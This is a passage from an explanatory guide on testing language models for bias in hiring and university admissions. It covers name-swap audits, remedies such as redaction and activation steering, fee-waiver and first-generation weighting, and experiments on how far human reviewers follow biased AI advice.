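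A model can recognize someone's background without acting on it. When Chen and Xiao asked for suitability scores, any effect common to the minority groups was below 0.13 points out of 100. Karvonen and Marks, however, found that a line about a college alumni network could change interview rates. Models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but adjusting only the model's internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap, so race was probably part of the reason.

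Audits should also compare groups that matter in the local job market, such as castes in India. Roy and colleagues cite one study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no significant effect of caste, sex or region in interview transcripts.

Equal average scores don't rule out unequal treatment, because a model can weigh the same qualification differently for different groups, as Hoffmann and colleagues found on a small scale.

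### Bias that develops during repeated hiring

In all of these audits, the model has no memory of how earlier candidates turned out, but an AI agent that hires people over several months might. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, Princeton and Chicago, 2025) tests whether a model with this kind of memory would form stereotypes of its own.

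The model played a hiring consultant in a fictional city and filled 40 jobs, one at a time. For each job, it chose among applicants from four villages, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and then received feedback on whether the person it chose was a good fit. The villages were invented, so the model had no existing stereotypes about them, and people from every village were equally likely to succeed.

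The models still sorted the villages into different kinds of work, more strongly than human participants did, and newer and larger models did it more than older ones. For example, if the first Tufa lawyer does well, the model picks another Tufa for the next legal job, and that person probably does well too. Because the model never hires an Aima lawyer, it gets no evidence that one would have been just as good. Each choice looks reasonable given the results so far, but the overall pattern has no basis.

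Telling the model to be fair helped only somewhat. A bonus for variety worked much better. The model received an extra point the first time it hired someone from a village for a type of job, half a point the second, a third of a point the third, and so on. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have. In real hiring, though, the bonus would reward decisions based on group membership, which is itself a form of unequal treatment.

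In a similar task about resettling refugees, most models relied less on ethnicity when they were also told the candidates' age and education. Real résumés contain much more information, so the bias may be smaller in hiring than in the game.

The finding mainly concerns tools that keep a record of past hires and their results. A tool that scores each application in a fresh session has no such record. To check a tool that keeps one, a tester can give it a long series of simulated hires in which every group succeeds equally often, and see whether it starts to send different groups to different jobs.

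### Age and disability

There is much less evidence on age and disability. Kline and colleagues found that employers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to contact applicants whose high school graduation dates implied an age over 40. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity.

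They also cite a study in which disability-related awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of a résumé, even though an award should count in the applicant's favor. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models that looked unbiased on standard tests still linked age with negative words. This is a good reason to test whether a model rejects older applicants, although the association alone doesn't show that it would.

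Age is hard to audit because older applicants usually have more experience. A tester can keep the listed jobs the same and change only the graduation date. For disability, the tester can compare how the model treats an application listing an award from a disability organization with how it treats one listing an equally impressive award from another organization.

### Remedies

Employers can hide information about an applicant's group, instruct the model to ignore it, or use a model whose internal processing someone has changed.

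#### Redaction

Removing names, pronouns and photographs is probably the best first step. It takes little effort, works with any model and guarantees that those particular details can't affect the model's output. Rozado also found that masking demographic information can reduce unfair treatment.

Even without a name, the rest of a résumé can contain clues to a candidate's race or sex. Software can delete a languages field fairly easily, but mentions of community work and interests are spread through ordinary sentences, and removing them all would also remove real evidence of, for example, leadership. Since these clues had almost no effect on scores in Chen and Xiao's test, an employer should measure whether they matter for its own tool before trying to remove them. To do this, the tester redacts the names from matched résumés that also differ in such clues, and runs the audit again.

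#### Instructions

Telling the model not to discriminate is even easier, but much less reliable. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. All four worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic company details, some combinations of model, context and instruction still had gaps of up to 15 points.

A badly chosen instruction can make unequal treatment worse. When Keita and colleagues told models to base a salary only on the name, with the full résumé still in the prompt, the salary gap between men and women grew in eight of ten combinations of model and role. Nobody would use that instruction in practice, but the result shows that drawing attention to a cue can increase its effect.

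#### Changes inside the model

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks collected activations for texts about Black and White people and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

While the model reads an application, their method moves its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

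$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \left( \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{u} - b \right) \mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction (with length 1), and $b$ is the midpoint. Suppose the average position along the direction is 4 for one group and 2 for the other. The midpoint is 3, so the method sets every applicant's position along the direction to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

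The method brought the gaps in four open-weight models below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked on the college clues, although the researchers had found the directions with artificial texts that signaled race more directly. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly for three of the models, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

This is the most effective of the three remedies where the researchers compared it with instructions, but few employers can apply it themselves because it requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. An employer would have to run an open-weight model or find a vendor that does. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes, so the method would need new directions and new tests for age, disability or other ethnic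 groups.

An employer should run the same audit before and after any remedy, and compare the number of discordant pairs as well as the gap. Suppose that in 5,000 pairs, the decision favors the White name in 200 and the Black name in 100 before the change, a gap of 2 points. If each is favored in 150 afterward, the gap is zero, but the name still decides the outcome in 300 pairs. If each is favored in only 10, the remedy has made the decisions depend much less on the name.

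## Judging a model for university admissions

In a hiring audit, two applications that differ only in the name should get the same result. In admissions, a university may want some facts about an applicant's background to change the result. For example, it may give extra credit to applicants who earned good grades at a poorly funded school or whose parents never went to college. The tester then has to check whether the model gives these facts the weight the university intends, so the university has to decide on that weight first.

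Parts of the earlier tests also apply to admissions. The model should still give the same answer when given the same application twice, and it should rank an applicant above someone from the same background with a weaker record. Close choices are harder to check, because two experienced admissions officers can disagree without either being wrong.

### Why a ranking can't describe a class

*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. Few cellists apply, so the department admits all of them, admits the same number of violinists, and gives the remaining places to bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits her and a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and two bassists lose their places. One new application changes the results of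 three other applicants, even though their own applications are the same.

A model that scores applicants one at a time can't follow this rule. If the university admits everyone above a fixed score, a new applicant never affects anyone else's result. If it ranks applicants and fills a fixed number of places, a new applicant can displace only the lowest-ranked person admitted. Dong and colleagues prove that neither method can represent a rule under which one new applicant changes several results. Both methods also fail when the person who loses a place depends on who the new applicant is, which happens even under a simple rule such as giving half the places to the applicants with the best English scores and the rest to those with the best math scores.

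Scores are still useful for choosing an incoming class. A model can give each applicant separate scores on several criteria, and the university can then apply a rule that considers all the applicants together.

The problem is worse for a model that learns from past decisions, as medical school screening models typically do, because those decisions depended on who else applied that year. Dong and colleagues tested this with admissions data from New York City high schools. Predictions became less accurate as the applicant pool grew more different from the one used in training, and accuracy fell more at schools where a new applicant could change more admission outcomes.

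### A test with 30,000 fictional applicants

The largest test of language models on admissions decisions is probably *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated 30,000 fictional applicants who resembled real American ones in certain ways. For example, scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, rose with family income. Each profile listed the applicant's grades, SAT score, activities, leadership roles, awards, type of high school and ZIP code. It also showed whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver, which lets low-income students apply for free, and whether they would be the first in their family to go to college. The profiles had no essays or recommendation letters.

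Four open-weight models, versions of Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Llama with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played the role of an admissions committee member at 60 real institutions and answered "admit" or "reject". Twenty of the institutions had acceptance rates below 15%, 20 had rates from 15% to 30%, and 20 had rates from 30% to 50%. The experiment took about 5 million prompts, including a smaller run in which the models also gave reasons. The models are now old and were small even at the time, so their results are a poor guide to current products.

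The models often ignored how selective the institution was. The researchers gave them either a range for the institution's acceptance rate or the exact rate. At the least selective institutions, Gemma admitted 74.2% of applicants when given the range, which was 30% to 50%, and 33.3% when given the exact rate. Mistral admitted at least 40% of applicants to institutions that accept fewer than 15%, with either prompt, while Llama rejected almost everyone.

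A model that evaluates one applicant at a time has no information about how many others are just as good, so an acceptance rate is only a rough guide to how strict it should be. The comparison may even make Mistral look better than it should. Every institution received the same general pool of applicants, but the people who apply to highly selective universities are probably stronger, so a realistic committee at one of those universities would have admitted even fewer from this pool.

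Asking the model to score each applicant, then admitting from the top until the places run out, would control the number of students admitted but would not correct a model that weighs their qualifications badly.

### How much a fee waiver counts

Nghiem and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of each attribute. They report each effect as an odds ratio, which is the number by which the attribute multiplies the odds of admission. Those odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection.

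According to their text, a fee waiver multiplied the odds by 1.86 to 5.87 when the prompt gave only the range of acceptance rates. For an applicant with a 15% chance, the odds are 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. With the lower ratio, the new odds and the new chance are

$$0.176 \times 1.86 = 0.328, \qquad \frac{0.328}{1 + 0.328} \approx 25\%$$

With the higher ratio, the chance is about 51%, but that ratio may be a mistake. The researchers' regression table has no fee-waiver ratio above 2.25 for these prompts, or above 4.15 for the prompts with the exact acceptance rate. A ratio of 4.15 would raise a 15% chance to 42%.

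These conversions leave everyone else's chances unchanged, which can't happen when the number of places is fixed. Suppose 1,000 applicants have equal academic records, 300 of them qualify for a fee waiver, and the university has 150 places. If the waiver made no difference, those 300 would get 45 places on average. With an odds ratio of 2.25, they would get about 69, and everyone else's chance of admission would fall from 15% to just under 12%. With an odds ratio of 4.15, they would get about 87, and everyone else's chance would fall to 9%.

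Gemma's ratio was 2.25 with the range and 4.15 with the exact acceptance rate, so a detail that has nothing to do with hardship could shift 18 of the 150 places.

#### Converting the waiver into academic performance

An admissions committee may find it hard to say whether 2.25 is too high. A comparison with academic performance is easier to discuss. The researchers combined grades, SAT scores and activities into one index and divided the applicants into five equal groups, or quintiles. For Gemma, moving up one quintile multiplied the odds of admission by 2.73. Because odds ratios multiply, the exchange rate is a ratio of logarithms:

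$$\text{value of a fee waiver in quintiles} = \frac{\ln 2.25}{\ln 2.73} = \frac{0.811}{1.004} \approx 0.81$$

In Gemma's assessments, a fee waiver helped an applicant about as much as moving up 0.8 of an academic quintile, or roughly 16 places in a ranking of 100 applicants. The equivalent was 0.66 of a quintile for Mistral and 0.69 for Qwen.

Being the first in the family to attend college counted for much more in two of the models. It was worth 0.63 quintiles in Gemma, 1.6 in Mistral and 2.6 in Qwen. With Qwen, a first-generation applicant in the second-lowest quintile had better odds than an otherwise identical applicant two quintiles higher whose parents had gone to college. Few universities would want to give that much weight to one answer on an application.

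The models also responded much more to explicit labels than to other signs of income. Living in a richer ZIP code raised an applicant's odds by 3% to 8% per income quintile, and attending a public high school lowered them slightly. A poor applicant who didn't claim a fee waiver would therefore have gained nothing from the models' apparent preference for low-income students, and might have lost a little.

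### What changed when the models gave reasons

In the smaller run, the models had to explain each decision in up to five sentences before making it. Llama, which had been rejecting nearly everyone, now admitted plausible numbers at each type of institution. Gemma and Mistral became stricter, while Qwen became slightly more lenient.

Nghiem and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about how reasoning affects the models' preference for poorer applicants. They write in the abstract that reasoning amplifies this preference, but in their discussion of the regression they write that it generally weakens the effects of a fee waiver and first-generation status. With reasoning, the odds ratio for first-generation status fell in all three models they could compare, but the ratio for a fee waiver fell only in Mistral and rose in the other two.

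Part of the explanation is that the effect of academic performance changed as well. Mistral's odds ratio for one performance quintile dropped from 2.94 to 1.58, so its decisions depended less on academic records too. As with the weights of different models, the fair comparison is between ratios of weights:

| Model | Fee waiver in quintiles, decision only | Fee waiver in quintiles, with reasons | First generation in quintiles, decision only | First generation in quintiles, with reasons |
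|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.81 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Mistral | 0.66 | 1.16 | 1.62 | 2.76 |
| Qwen | 0.69 | 1.01 | 2.60 | 2.70 |

Every model gave a fee waiver more weight relative to academic performance when it gave reasons than when it didn't. The relative weight of first-generation status rose sharply in Mistral, stayed about the same in Qwen and fell in Gemma. The abstract is therefore mostly right about the relative weight of hardship, and the regression discussion is mostly right about the raw odds ratios.

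The abstract also relies on evidence from the models' explanations. When the models had to explain their decisions, they reversed some rejections of poorer applicants with weak records, often citing hardship as the reason. The researchers had GPT-4o mini label 60,000 of the explanations. In 34% of them, the models used hardship to justify admitting someone despite a weak record.

The labels also suggest that some models count the absence of hardship as a fault. When an applicant's parents had gone to college, about 46% of the explanations treated this as a point against the applicant. The models' written reasons may differ from what affected the decision. Still, a rejected applicant would have good grounds to object to such an explanation.

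### Evidence on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with current models. The closest evidence from 2026, from related tasks, suggests that neither the size nor the direction of the preference will carry over.

The three large models that AlDahoul and colleagues tested favored researchers from poorer countries, but the smaller Gemma and Llama models favored those from richer regions. In another study, versions of Gemma favored poorer applicants, so the task clearly affects which group a model favors.

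In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models gave affluent students more optimistic recommendations about college and were less likely to associate low-income students with ambitious plans. The pattern was strongest when the prompt contained little information about the student. Overall, though, the models slightly favored first-generation students. A university could therefore use a model that favors low-income applicants for admission but steers low-income students toward less ambitious choices when it advises them, so it would have to test the two uses separately.

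### Systems that universities use

One of the best-documented uses of a current language model is at Purdue University, where it helped choose students for a summer research program rather than a degree course. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) reports that the program received about 3,000 applications, which fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average, reduced to about 1,200. GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining applicant's statement of purpose on six criteria, for up to 18 points in total, and quoted passages to support its scores. The run took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

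The program coordinator reviewed the results in order of score and made the shortlist in about four hours. Previously, organizing a team of human graders had taken weeks. But four hours is only 12 seconds for each of the 1,200 people, and their statements were 500 to 2,000 words long. The coordinator can't have read most of them in full, so the shortlist depended heavily on GPT-5.2's scores and choice of quotations.

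Reviewing from the highest score down also leaves the least reliable scores until last. Aggarwal and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with two other OpenAI models. The highest and lowest of the three scores differed by an average of about 2 points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more, and by 4 points or more for those it scored below 10. The researchers did not formally compare the scores with human ones or test for unequal treatment. A simple next step would be to give experienced readers a mix of high- and low-scoring statements without showing them the scores.

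The team also rewrote its scoring criteria, replacing phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" with things a reader can verify, such as whether the applicant had applied for competitive opportunities. This made the scores more consistent and easier to check. But the new criteria may favor students who had the time and money to pursue such opportunities, especially since one criterion rewards looking for them outside the student's own university.

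#### Essay scoring

Virginia Tech (2025) says its essay reader, which is also at least partly a language model, took three years to develop and test. A two-point gap in scores now brings in a second person. Previously, two people scored each essay, and a third stepped in only if their scores differed by more than four points.

The lower threshold, which the university presents as a safeguard, isn't necessarily stricter. A model trained on past scores may rarely give a score far from the typical one, in which case large disagreements would be less common. The university reports that it tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its announcements don't include the results.

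The University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill has used software to score essays since 2019, before ChatGPT. The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) reports that the software, Project Essay Grade, rates writing from 1 to 4 and was trained on scores from the university's strongest readers. Readers can override its scores, and the university doesn't use it to eliminate applicants. After criticism, UNC updated its website. According to the update, as quoted by Gecker, AI programs "provide data points" about essays and transcripts, and trained people evaluate every application.

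Universities don't always disclose what kind of AI they use:

| Institution | What the system does | Language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue, summer research program | Scores statements of purpose | Yes, GPT-5.2 |
| Virginia Tech | Gives each short essay a second score | Yes, at least in part |
| UNC-Chapel Hill | Scores grammar and writing | Apparently not; an older machine learning system |
| Caltech | Interviews applicants about research they submit | Probably, since it is a chatbot |
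| North Carolina State | Summarizes application and transcript data | Not stated |
| Zucker School of Medicine | Screens applications before the committee | Not stated |

Faculty members review videos of the Caltech interviews that Gecker describes. At North Carolina State, a person reads the essay and the whole application after seeing the AI summary, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. The University of Pennsylvania, like the University of Southern California, leaves evaluation to its staff, according to Penn's *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process*.

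### AI-written essays complicate the scores

A language model can match human essay ratings fairly well. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had a language model score essays for an American master's program in public policy on grammar, style, clarity, response to the question, personal voice, commitment to public service and leadership. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers fitted weights for the seven scores to match the officers' ratings. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, so it accounted for about half of the variation in them.

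Applicants now use AI to write their essays. In 2025, 56% of the program's applicants submitted at least one essay that detection software classified as mainly AI-written, although the program prohibited this. After ChatGPT appeared, the essays' grammar, style and clarity improved sharply, but their content improved much less. A system that scores mainly grammar and style, as UNC's does, may therefore increasingly measure whether applicants used AI.

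Admissions officers seem to react differently to AI-written essays than models do. Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or by 2.6 points compared with applicants whose essays were equally good. The typical applicant who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays, so the second figure adds up to about 6 points. The study wasn't randomized, so unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of the gap. But officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Polish could therefore raise an essay's rating from a model but lower it from a human reader.

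*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) reports that estimated AI use in college essays rose most among lower-income applicants in 2024. Greater use was also associated with a larger drop in predicted chance of admission for them than for richer applicants. A university could therefore give low-income applicants credit for hardship and take some of it back through the essay score. Nghiem and colleagues' test couldn't detect this because its profiles had no essays.

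### How much should hardship count?

One reason to give hardship weight is that it helps predict how well a student will do. Someone who scored 1300 on the SAT while working every evening may have more potential than someone who got the same score with a private tutor. A university can partly check this by comparing the later grades of students who had the same scores but different backgrounds. However, it will have grades only for the students it admitted, just as an employer has performance records only for the people it hired.

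The other reason is that the university wants to offer more places to people who have had fewer opportunities. It can't use students' later grades to decide how much weight to give this goal, because that depends on what the university is for.

Nghiem and colleagues point out that richer applicants tend to report more leadership roles and awards, so a model that ignores applicants' circumstances will partly reward wealth. They also cite evidence that real admissions often disadvantage first-generation and low-income applicants, so a model that copies past decisions isn't neutral either. But they found that the models penalized some strong applicants for having no hardship to report, which they consider a departure from holistic review. Labels such as "first-generation" and "eligible for a fee waiver" are also crude. Some first-generation applicants have rich parents, and a family just above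 the income limit for a fee waiver may be nearly as poor as one just below it.

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) argues that fairness tests should account for conditions such as local school funding as well as race and sex. Its mathematical model of admissions has a rich region and a poor one, with minority applicants more concentrated in the poor one. Academic preparation depends on region, not race. Under these assumptions, a preference based only on race, even where the law allows one, would help a minority applicant from the rich region but not a White applicant from the poor one.

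That is a good argument for measuring local conditions, but the conclusion depends on race making no difference within a region. If a school treats students of different races differently, its funding won't reflect that. A university that considers local conditions still needs the matched tests for race and sex.

### Writing down the weights and testing against them

Many American colleges publish how much importance they give each admissions factor, but only in broad categories. In the 2021–22 figures that Nghiem and colleagues collected, the University of Florida rated first-generation status "important" and the University of California, Davis rated it "considered". These ratings are of little use for testing a model, because "considered" describes both Gemma, which weighted first-generation status at 0.63 quintiles, and Qwen, which weighted it at 2.6.

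A model is easier to test against numerical weights. *Quantifying Holistic Review* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) gives weights for an academic score: 0.40 for grades, 0.25 for course difficulty, 0.15 for the SAT, and 0.10 each for an English test and for top marks in advanced courses. Zeng and Shen tested their system only on synthetic data, so these weights are illustrative. They also calculated weights with a statistical method that looks for the main patterns of variation among applicants, and it gave grades a weight of only 0.13. Because this method only measures how applicants differ, people have to choose weights that reflect what the university values.

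For hardship, the committee could choose an exchange rate with academic performance. Suppose it decides that a fee waiver should count for half a quintile. If one quintile multiplies the odds of admission by 2.73, as it did for Gemma, the target odds ratio for the waiver is

$$2.73^{0.5} \approx 1.65$$

Gemma's ratio of 2.25 is too high, and its ratio of 3.67 when it gave reasons is much too high. The committee should set an acceptable range, such as 0.3 to 0.7 quintiles, because neither its own judgment nor the measurement is exact.

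If committee members can't agree on a number, they can each judge the same 50 or so invented applicants, and the tester can calculate the weights their decisions imply. This will show how much they disagree, though not who is right.

The tester should vary hardship and academic performance independently, using the university's own prompt and complete applications, including essays. Each profile should have three versions: one that says the applicant qualifies for a fee waiver, one that says they don't, and one that doesn't mention it. If the version that says they don't qualify scores lower than the one that doesn't mention it, the model is penalizing applicants for not being poor. The tester can also move the same information from the form to the essay to see whether the model responds to the hardship or only to the label.

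If the weights are wrong, rewording the prompt may not fix them reliably, because Gemma's weights changed so much with the acceptance rate. It is safer to hide the fee waiver and first-generation status from the model, have it score the rest of the application, and add the intended credit for both with a fixed formula. Officers would still read about circumstances that no formula covers, such as an illness in the family.

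Even if a model weighs each applicant correctly, the admitted class may not be the one the university wants, so the last test uses a whole applicant pool. The university can run the complete process on last year's applications and check whether the resulting class meets its goals, such as enough students in each subject and a certain share from low-income families. It should then change the pool, for example by adding 10% more applicants from one region, and run the process again. New York City's education department uses a similar method to estimate applicants' chances at its high schools. It simulates the schools' actual admission rules on a whole pool of applicants instead of training a model on past decisions.

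## What changes when a person makes the final choice

The tests described so far treat the model's answer as the final decision. In practice, a person usually makes the final choice, and many organizations assume that this person will catch the model's mistakes. Reviewers can do so only if they look at the applicants the model got wrong and are willing to overrule it. Experiments on whether reviewers catch these mistakes have produced sharply different results, probably because they put reviewers in very different situations.

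### How advice shapes the choice

The model probably has the most influence on whom the reviewer looks at. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, recruiters received all 25,536 applicants assigned to the AI track, including 19,133 who never completed the AI interview. They could shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on the 287 who had completed the interview and passed it. A recruiter with 35 places to fill and 25,000 files needs some way to narrow them down.

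The order of a list has a similar effect when nobody can read all of it. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, view about 106 CVs per job from a database of more than 180,000 (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). A candidate ranked 500th has little chance of being considered, even though nobody decided to reject them.

A score can also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people estimated a value after seeing some background information and a high or low number. On average, their estimates fell 51% of the way from the number to the true value when the number came before the information, and 68% of the way when it came after, so the later number had less pull. The task wasn't hiring, but the result suggests that a recruiter who sees a score of 62 before opening a résumé may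 judge the résumé differently from one who reads it first.

Written summaries are harder to check than they look. The AI reports in Aka and colleagues' experiments linked to the full interview, but recruiters rarely opened it. If a report wrongly stated that a candidate didn't know JavaScript, the recruiter would probably never find out. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its score.

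AI's influence can start even earlier. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who believed they had the final say, but AI tools were helping to define the job's requirements, write the interview rubrics and summarize the interviews. A recruiter can easily overrule a score, but is less likely to question the criteria behind it. The researchers also warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, may lose the skills they need to oversee the tools. The study relied on a small group's descriptions of their own work, so it can't show how common these problems are.

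### Biased advice about equally good candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that reviewers pass on a model's bias. In the study, 528 people in the US screened résumés for 16 jobs, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, included to check whether participants were paying attention.

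The first round had no AI advice. The other three had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated these recommendations so that they could control the bias. They based the moderate level on how three real embedding models ranked résumés, and also tested the same bias in reverse. In the severely biased round, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

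Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant taking two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates. Figures in brackets show how often the advice favored White candidates.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
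| Moderately favors White candidates | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
| Severely favors White candidates | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Moderately favors the other group | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| Severely favors the other group | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. Distrusting the advice didn't reliably prevent this. Even among people who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against White candidates cut the chance of a mostly White selection for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

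Before screening the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate racial groups with high or low status. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between well-paid and poorly paid jobs, but no individual comparison was significant. This is weaker evidence than the University of Washington's announcement suggested when it said that the test reduced bias by 13%. The shifts of about 13 points were also away from stereotypes, which didn't always help minority candidates. For poorly paid jobs, participants chose Asian candidates less often. None of these results show that the test made people rely less on the AI.

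The experiment made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could use the recommendations to break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. Each person also saw only one moderately biased set, which isn't enough to detect a 74% preference. Participants came from an online panel and were not professional recruiters, and the researchers excluded the 15% of original rounds in which they chose the unqualified candidate. The study therefore doesn't show that recruiters would accept a bad candidate on a model's advice.

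Human review is a poor remedy for bias between closely matched candidates, which is where a model's bias does most of its harm. A reviewer who handles one shortlist at a time can't see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of them, so finding it requires an audit.

### Professionals who ignore the advice

Professionals followed a model much less closely in the experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had completed an arithmetic task or a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

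One group had no AI. A second saw grades from a model that used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans. A third saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither. Both were older predictive models, not language models.

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The professionals also followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which one they were using.

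The AI's advice still affected which candidates the professionals chose. Without AI, they favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the discriminatory one they favored men. Their own stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. Human review therefore introduced the reviewers' biases without removing the model's. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes from this study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

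Having more information besides the advice may explain why these professionals followed it so much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. The professionals had just stated which characteristics they preferred, and the applicants they then saw differed on those characteristics. Participants in the other experiment had almost nothing except the advice to help them choose among four equal candidates. People may rely on a model most when they have no strong opinion of their own.

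Reliance also seems to depend on how good people think the model is. In an older experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 recruiters to judge the math ability of 44 applicants each, using profiles of real people whose test results he knew. Some recruiters got advice from a model that was right about 85% of the time, others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which. Recruiters did better with either model than with no advice. But those with the weaker model spent longer on each application and scored higher on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence than those with the stronger one.

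The difference wasn't significant when he counted only right and wrong decisions, so it is weak evidence for deliberately buying a worse model. It would be more sensible for an employer to recheck its reviewers' attention after upgrading the model, because they may start to read less carefully.

### The admissions field experiment

Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission to a selective American university. They trained one on a single year of past admissions decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Those scores differed by an average of about two steps on a 10-step scale.

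For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers saw only that score, with no margin of error, and didn't know which model had produced it. They couldn't tell that an applicant with a 5 might have received a 7 from an equally good model.

Showing the higher score hardly seemed to affect admission. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, it raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The effect also didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

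The result rules out anything close to the reliance that Wilson and colleagues found, but not a smaller effect that could matter. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and an increase of one point would raise a 4% chance by a quarter, to 5%.

The experiment also compared scores from two models, with no condition in which officers saw no score. If both models undervalued the same kind of applicant, the comparison wouldn't reveal any effect on the officers. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or gave it real weight but discounted small differences.

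The officers were experienced, read essays and recommendation letters as well as the score, and used the score only as a rough guide. The scores came from predictive algorithms, not language models, but a university could use a language model's score in the same way. It is less clear whether officers would stay as independent if the model also gave them a fluent summary and a list of reasons. This experiment tested only a numerical score, and it didn't vary the features of the setting that may have protected applicants.

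### The strongest case for review

The best argument for human review is that people and models make different mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants, and a recruiter working alone would wrongly reject 20. If their mistakes are independent and the employer rejects only applicants whom both reject, it will wrongly reject 2 of the 100.

Now suppose the recruiter sees the model's verdict first and simply adopts it 80% of the time. Of the model's 10 mistakes, 8 go straight through. The recruiter judges the other 2 independently and wrongly rejects 20% of them, or 0.4 on average, so about 8.4 qualified people lose out. The recruiter is just as skilled in both cases, but most of the benefit has gone. (These numbers are invented, and the first rule also lets through more unqualified people, so someone has to settle the disagreements.)

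Reviewers can also have information that the model lacks. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, where staff who used their own judgment alongside an algorithm reduced the gap between the rates at which they took up cases of Black and White children from 20% for the algorithm alone to 9%. In another study they cite, staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

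Discretion can also make decisions worse. Lee and colleagues describe a bail reform in Kentucky under which judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions when the defendant was Black. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to make worse hires.

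In recruiting, the best evidence that a combination can beat both people and AI comes from Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works there, analyzed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, a matching system recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter decided whether to look at them before searching the database by hand. The table gives the selection-rate ratio for women compared with men:

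| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
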